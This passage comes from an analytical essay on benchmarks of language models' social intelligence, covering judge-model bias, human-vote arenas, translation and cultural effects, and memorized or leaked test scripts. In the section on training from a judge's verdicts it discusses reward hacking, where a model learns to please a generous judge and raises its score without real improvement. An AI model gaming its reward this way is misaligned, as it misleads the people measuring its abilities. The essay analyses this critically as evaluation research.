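A yes-or-no verdict on whether a character reached its goal isn't much safer. For *AgentSense*, people checked 584 verdicts from 100 conversations, and GPT-4o agreed with them 82% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 79% and Llama-3-70B 74%. But across the 11 models tested, characters reached their goals 73% of the time on average. If the checked sample was similar, a judge that always answered yes would have agreed with people about as often as Llama-3-70B did.

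The three judges could also disagree widely. In the same conversations, Llama-2-13B reached 17% of its goals according to GPT-4o, 30% according to Qwen2.5-72B and 72% according to Llama-3-70B. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B tended to favour models from their own families. A majority vote among judges from different companies helps with this bias, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

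Human raters are an imperfect standard too. In the original SOTOPIA study, they agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. When GPT-4 disagreed with them, however, it was more likely to be too generous than too strict.

### Training a model on a judge's verdicts

A generous judge does more harm once a model trains on its verdicts, because the model can learn to please the judge. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B in this way. They first had to get from one score for a whole conversation to a reward for each line in it. GPT-4o read the finished conversation and estimated each line's contribution on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward was then

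reward for a line = goal score × contribution of the line.

Suppose Joan's conversation scores 8 for its goal. If GPT-4o rates the contribution of her offer to help with the sofa at 0.9 and her greeting at 0.1, the two lines earn rewards of 7.2 and 0.8. The researchers calculated similar rewards for the relationship and knowledge scales, put all three on a common scale and averaged them. They trained a second model to predict each line's reward from the dialogue up to that point, and trained the Qwen model to write lines that would earn high rewards.

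With GPT-4o as its partner, the trained model scored 7.17 for goals on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, slightly above GPT-4o's 6.97. Yu and colleagues also had people rate three versions of the Qwen model, this time with a different partner.

| Version of the model | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewarded for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
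| Rewarded for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

From the first version to the last, GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.97 points and human ratings by 0.48. The difference comes mainly from the last step, which raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 and human ratings by 0.09.

Yu and colleagues deny that their method leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure. They point out that the improvement holds with five partners and five judge models, and that human raters also noticed it. But the other judges may favor the same things GPT-4o does, and by the human ratings only about half of the measured gain was real.

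*SocialRL*'s training method rewards a model over a whole conversation instead of one line at a time, and gives more weight to rapport early and to the goal in the middle. Four small models gained an average of 9.2 percentage points in goal achievement across four sets of scenarios. In a check on 100 conversations, the judge's goal scores had a correlation of 0.93 with people's scores.

That is a high figure, but a correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that scored every conversation two points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. In Yu and colleagues' data, the correlation with human ratings was highest, at 0.87, for the version that GPT-4o overrated most. Researchers who train a model against a judge should therefore report average human scores from before and after training, as Yu and colleagues did, as well as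 the correlation.

One example in *SocialRL* shows how debatable a verdict can be. Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster, without spoiling the mood. Before training, the model playing Ethan politely agrees with everything until Benjamin suggests a one-minute limit, and it scores 0. After training, the model proposes a timer, accepts Benjamin's suggestion of ninety seconds, and scores 1. Benjamin agrees to a limit in both conversations, and the limit is stricter in the one that failed. The judge evidently gave credit for Ethan's initiative, which is reasonable if the score measures skill but odd if it measures whether he reached his goal.

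### Letting people vote

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used human judges in *Social Arena*. The team, most of whom work at Alibaba, generated 5,702 scenarios with one of the company's Qwen models. To vary them, they drew one category at random from each of several lists, which covered features such as the type of relationship, whether the characters' interests conflict and how formal the setting is.

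In one scenario, two former colleagues meet at a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is being reorganised and he has worked weekends for three weeks. Jamie mentions answering emails at two in the morning, and the model has to reply as Alex. It first writes what Alex thinks both men feel and intend, then a reply of one to three sentences.

Two anonymous models answer each scenario. At least three trained annotators then say which answer is better, or that both are good or both poor, and explain why. The votes feed into an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. If two models have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected share of wins for A is

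1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Wang and colleagues collected 17,676 votes on 15 models. GPT-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the highest ratings, with little difference between them. Open models ranked in the middle, and three smaller ones (Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think) came last. The large open model Qwen3.5-397B did much worse than Qwen3-Max, although they score similarly on science and coding tests. Alibaba has an interest in Qwen3-Max's result, but the annotators didn't know which model had written which reply. The ranking also changed with the type of scenario, so the best model in a quarrel may not be the best in a friendship.

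The arena's annotation cost $132,400, or about $7.50 per vote. SocialEval's 153 scripts cost about $6,100 to write and can be used to test any number of new models without further human work. The arena compared each pair of models in about 56 scenarios, so comparing one new model with the other 15 at the same rate would take roughly 2,500 votes and cost about $19,000.

In return, the arena avoids a judge model, which seems important for this task. On 152 comparisons with expert verdicts, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max each matched the experts 43% to 45% of the time, while human annotators matched them 84% of the time. Guessing among the four possible verdicts would give 25%. These comparisons may have been clearer than most, since any two annotators agreed only about 57% of the time in the full set, where all three agreed in 39% of cases and two of the three in 53%.

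Judge models therefore look much better in *SocialRL* than in the arena, but the tasks are different. A judge in *SocialRL* can decide whether Ethan got Benjamin to play faster mostly by reading what happened, but to choose between two sensible replies to Jamie, a judge in the arena needs a sense of how he would take them.

#### Does behaviour lag behind understanding?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much better at understanding people than at acting on that understanding. They sorted the annotators' comments into 100 themes and found that six of the ten most common were about behaviour, with more criticism than praise.

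This evidence is weak. Of the 100 themes, 60 are about behaviour, so we would expect six of the top ten to be about behaviour even if no kind of theme drew more comments than another. The comments about understanding were also overwhelmingly negative. The annotators were told to prefer a correct analysis of somebody's feelings only if it led to better behaviour, so the two ratings weren't independent.

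The conclusion may still be right. *SI-Bench* offers better support for it, because its strongest model beat the human expert at identifying motives but not at replying. SimpleToM found a similar gap between models' ability to identify what a character knows and their ability to predict what the character will do.

#### One reply has no consequences

Wang and colleagues reject multiple choice because it reduces social situations to "static, decontextualized selections". This describes many static tests fairly, but it fits SocialEval less well, because there the model reads long stretches of dialogue and its choice changes the story. Their point about wording still applies to SocialEval. When models wrote their own lines for its scripts, a third or more of those lines resembled none of the options.

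The arena has the opposite weakness. Alex might offer Jamie a job, which could rescue or humiliate him, but the conversation ends before anyone finds out. The instructions tell annotators to put long-term interests first, so they have to imagine what would happen next. SocialEval also relies on imagined outcomes, but its scripts include them, so anyone can read them and disagree.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that seeing what happens next helps when judging a line. Training on GPT-4o's ratings of lines raised the goal score from 6.76 to 7.81 when GPT-4o had read the whole conversation, but the score after training was 6.69 when it had read only the dialogue up to that line. People may be better than GPT-4o at foreseeing a reply's effect, but nobody has checked the arena's votes against how the conversations would have continued. Wang and colleagues chose single replies mainly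 because longer conversations cost more to annotate, and plan to add longer ones later.

*SI-Bench* has the same limitation, although its dialogues are real. The other person in the dialogue never saw the model's reply, so annotators could judge only how good the reply looked. SocialVeil, a test from February 2026, makes simulated conversation more realistic by adding barriers to communication between the characters.

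### Comparing the formats

The formats differ most in how easily a researcher can find the choice that caused a failure. In a branching script, the researcher can return to the point where Joan told Victor to keep the van, choose the other line while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the ending changes.

A researcher can rewind a simulation too, but Victor may answer differently each time, so a fair comparison would take many runs from the same point. Yu and colleagues instead used contribution scores, which take less work. Different models' scores for the same lines correlated at more than 0.7, so the models mostly agree about which lines mattered, but researchers would still need the repeated runs to establish whether the models are right.

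| Format | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Source of the verdict | Tracing a failure to one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static test | Low: nothing follows from an answer | High | Low once someone has written the questions | Answer key | Easy, but the choice has no consequences |
| Branching script | Medium: connected scenes with prewritten lines | High | About $40 per script for SocialEval, then little per model | Endings marked by the writers | Easy: replay the story with another line |
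| Open-ended simulation | Fairly high: free conversation, usually with another model | Low: depends on the partner and the judge | Little human work, but many model replies | Judge model, with people checking a sample | Hard: needs many reruns or a judge's estimate |
| Chain of simulated conversations | Fairly high: the characters share a past | Lower still: differences build up along the chain | Higher, because models process a growing history | Judge model, sometimes with a checklist | Very hard: the cause may lie many conversations back |
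| Single reply with human votes | Medium: free wording, but no response | Medium: same scenarios, but voters differ | About $7.50 per vote in the arena | Majority of at least three people | The reply is known, but its consequences are not |
| Single reply to a real message | High up to the reply, then nothing follows | Medium: same messages, but raters differ | Human ratings for every new model | Human annotators | The reply is known, but its consequences are not |

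## Translation, culture and familiar plots

SocialEval's scriptwriters wrote all 153 scripts in Chinese, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate them into English. Every model they tested scored lower in English, and so did people on average. Faulty translation, Chinese social conventions in the endings, or the models' command of the two languages could explain this. Many of the scripts also borrow from well-known films and legends, so a model may rely on a memorized plot instead of working out what happens.

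### From Chinese into English

The translation prompt told GPT-4o to give the implied meaning of idioms, match each character's tone to the profile and keep names consistent. Professional translators then reviewed the English text for faithfulness and repeated the checks that inspectors had applied to the originals. They accepted 97% of the text on average. Chen and colleagues don't say whether that means 97% of scripts or of lines, or what happened to the rest.

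Some translation errors remain. In a spy story, the profile calls the main character Aurora, but a chef greets him as "Jiguang", the Chinese word for aurora written in Latin letters. English readers may think these are two people, though the name is the same in Chinese. The main character's name changes like this in at least five of the 28 stories with published extracts.

Forms of address cause subtler problems. A student called Daguang, fleeing from zombies, calls a man "uncle" and then asks him who he is. Chinese speakers often use the Chinese word for "uncle" to politely address an older man they don't know, but in English "uncle" suggests a relative.

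### Why scores fell in English

The table shows how many percentage points players lost when they moved from Chinese to English.

| Player | Goal achievement score | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Average of 28 models | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| o1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.5 | 4.1 |

Chen and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between each model's results in the two languages tend to favor one language. For both scores, p was below 0.001, so such a lopsided result would be very unlikely if language made no difference.

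Every model read the same translations. If GPT-4o's translation had made a dozen scripts unwinnable, every model's score would have dropped, by about 3 points on average. The test therefore shows that these English scripts are harder for models than the Chinese ones, but it does not show whether models have less social intelligence in English.

The human results are weaker evidence. Even if all the attempts were independent, the loss of 6.7 points in the stories is only about 1.6 standard errors. On the ability questions, people did better in English in four of the five groups. Their overall score fell only because their score on the self-management questions dropped from 80.5% to 74.5%. It is also unclear whether each participant was a native speaker of both languages.

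Weak English can't be the main cause of the models' losses. Llama and Mistral models learned mostly from English text, yet they lost about as much as Alibaba's Qwen. The five models that lost least in the stories were all strong: o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, o1 and Claude 3 Opus. That would fit losses caused by translation errors, because a stronger model is more likely to work out that Aurora and Jiguang are the same person.

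The story prompts also differed, because only the Chinese one mentions a target ending. That difference can't explain why models' scores fell just as much on the ability questions, where the two prompts match.

Social conventions are harder to rule out. The endings are the same in both languages, but a model given the English text may predict the reactions typical of an English-speaking country. A writer in another country might have had Ming Qin's bullies back off when he stood up to them.

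To separate these causes, researchers could commission a second set of scripts in English and translate it into Chinese. If models do better in Chinese, they should score higher in Chinese on both sets. If translation lowers scores, they should do better on each set in its original language. Social conventions could also produce that second pattern, so researchers would need another check, such as telling the model in English that a story takes place in China. This should help a model that expected the wrong conventions, but it wouldn't correct a name changed in translation.

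Scripts written separately in each language would contain situations and reactions that local readers find natural. But the stories would differ in difficulty, so researchers could not compare raw scores across languages.

### Original dialogue in English and Korean

*Are they lovers or friends?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses original dialogue in both English and Korean. Its dataset, SCRIPTS, has 580 dialogues from 28 English-language film scripts and 567 from 32 Korean ones. A model reads a short scene, with letters in place of the characters' names, and identifies the relationship between two of the speakers. Three people who know the culture well label each possible relationship in a scene as highly likely, less likely or unlikely, so a scene can have several good answers.

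GPT-4o gave a highly likely answer for 79% of the English scenes and 69% of the Korean ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 76% and 59%. Kim and colleagues summarise their nine models' results as 75–80% in English and 58–69% in Korean, but the small open models scored much lower. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 41% and 32%. Letting models reason at length before answering made no significant difference.

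Kim and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's failures and attributed 46% of the Korean ones to features of the language or culture. For example, the word *eomeoni* literally means "mother", but Koreans also use it for a friend's mother or an older woman. Models often took it to mean that the speakers were parent and child. A translator would have to choose between "mother" and something like "ma'am", which would decide the meaning for the model.

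In another scene, people discuss a dead body without using the verb endings that show respect to a superior in Korean. GPT-4o mentioned this but still identified two of them as boss and subordinate, because one followed the other's instruction. English has no equivalent verb endings, so translation would remove the clue. SocialEval's English scripts therefore can't show whether a model can interpret the social signals of Chinese, and they contain few that are native to English.

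The ten-point gap in GPT-4o's scores doesn't measure culture alone, though. The two halves of SCRIPTS use different scenes, and GPT-4o also graded the answers. When people checked its grading, it was right about 98% of the time in English but only 86% in Korean. The English scripts came from a public website, whereas Kim and colleagues copied some of the Korean scripts from paper at the Korean Film Archive, so models are more likely to have been trained on the English ones.

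The gap may also be closing. GPT-5 gave a highly likely answer for 79% of the scenes in both languages, but implausible answers were still more common in Korean (24%) than in English (8%).

Training in the local language helps in some cases. Exaone 4.0, a model specialised for Korean, beat Llama-3.1-8B in Korean by 41% to 32% and lost to it in English by 32% to 41%. But *Too Polite to be Human* (2025), which compared models with Korean speakers on empathy in conversation, found that neither Korean training nor larger size made a significant difference. Most of the models showed more empathy than the Korean speakers did, which resembles the preference for friendly lines in SocialEval. The excess empathy is visible only because the study compared the models with people from the same culture.

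### Stories a model may already know

Films are useful for comparing cultures because, as *The Shape of Power* (2026) argues, their characters' language and behaviour reflect the norms of the place where the film was made. But a model may have been trained on the script, a plot summary or hundreds of reviews. This problem is common. *SocialNLI* (2025), a test of social inference, consists of scenes from the television series *Friends*, which is also a source for AgentSense.

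Models don't always make use of plots that may have appeared in their training data. In one SCRIPTS scene, a boy describes himself as "crazy, stupid, in love", and the dialogue appears to come from the 2011 film *Crazy, Stupid, Love*. The speakers are father and son, but GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all labelled them siblings. Removing the names probably made the film harder to recognise.

SocialEval keeps many character names from familiar stories. At least nine of the 28 stories with published extracts borrow recognisable characters or plots, including Cinderella, the pilgrims from *Journey to the West* and the Weaver Girl of Chinese legend. These extracts aren't a random sample, so the share among all 153 scripts could be higher or lower.

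Christine's story resembles the 2017 film *Lady Bird* down to small details. In both, the heroine is called Christine and has a friend called Julie, a father out of work and a brother who went to Berkeley and now works at a shop till. In the film, Christine's father secretly helps her apply for financial aid, and she goes to college in New York. A model that has memorised this plot may have Christine turn to her father. If the script rewards that choice, the model's score rises without any social judgement. The same memory lowers the score if the writers changed the plot so that asking him backfires.

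Two of the ability questions show how remembering a plot could help or hurt a model. One is about the manager of the Mille Collines hotel during the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the setting of the film *Hotel Rwanda*. In the film, the manager protects people by bribing officers, and the most fitting answer to the question includes offering an officer a gift, so knowing the film helps.

The other concerns Wei Qing, a real general who rose from servant in a princess's household to commander of Emperor Wu's armies. According to the script's own profile, he never built a faction, but in the most fitting answer he hurries to make friends at the palace. Two of the wrong answers rely on his sister's influence with the emperor. In reality his half-sister became empress, so a model that draws on the history might rate those answers as sensible.

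Remembering familiar plots could raise a model's overall score considerably. If a third of the scripts followed such plots, and memory raised the model's success in them from 45% to 65%, its overall score would rise by almost 7 points, nearly half of the human lead over DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese. But people remember stories too, and Chinese graduate students probably know *Journey to the West* better than most people do.

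Memory could contribute to the difference between the languages. One of the pilgrims is Zhi Zun Bao, a famous character from a Hong Kong film comedy. The English script sometimes calls him "Supreme Treasure", a name that a model is much less likely to link to the film.

### Leaked answers and what to do about them

The scripts and their answers have been public since 2025. This shouldn't have affected the published scores, because the 28 models came out before the test did. A newer model may have trained on the scripts, including the lines that lead to success. Unlike memory of a film, memory of the answers can only raise a score. If a 2026 model reached the goal in 80% of the scripts, that number alone wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from memorized answers.

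Public questions don't always inflate scores. The models Schlegel and colleagues tested outscored people by no wider a margin on emotional intelligence tests whose questions are online than on copyrighted ones. But those models dated from 2024, and a newer model needs to have memorized only about three choices to win a SocialEval story.

The easiest check is to show a model the characters and opening of each script and ask it to name the source. This would identify the scripts that need attention, but it can't prove that the model relied on its memory, since somebody who has seen *Lady Bird* can still think about what Christine should say. To detect leaked scripts, researchers could instead give the model the opening and ask for the next lines. A model that reproduced several invented lines word for word would almost certainly have seen them.

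Changing names is nearly as cheap, but a clever teenager who longs to leave Sacramento is still recognisable as Jane from Fresno. Changing the circumstances as well hides the source better, though someone then has to check that every ending still makes sense. Researchers could run the old and new versions and compare the scores. Since any rewriting may make a story easier or harder, they should also rewrite some stories that have no known source:

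effect of memory = (drop in familiar stories) − (drop in original stories).

If rewriting lowered a model's score by 12 points in familiar stories and by 2 in original ones, memory would account for about 10 of the 12 points. With 50 familiar scripts, the 12-point drop alone could have a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the comparison would detect only a large effect in a single model.

A private test set prevents leaks more reliably. Fifty new scripts would cost about $2,000, but a score based on them would have a standard error of about 7 points. Secrecy is also a particular problem for this kind of test, because outsiders couldn't read the endings and dispute the writers' view of what would happen. The test's makers could reduce this problem by publishing old scripts as they replace them. They would also need an agreement with the companies whose models they test, since running a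 closed model means sending the scripts to the company's servers.

Writing 153 new scripts each year would mean repeating the original four months of work and paying about $6,100 again. Some models would have to take both the old and new sets, because otherwise a higher score might only mean that the new stories were easier. The new scripts would also need new plots, and writers would avoid most of the familiar ones at no extra cost if they started from quarrels they had seen or taken part in instead of from popular videos.
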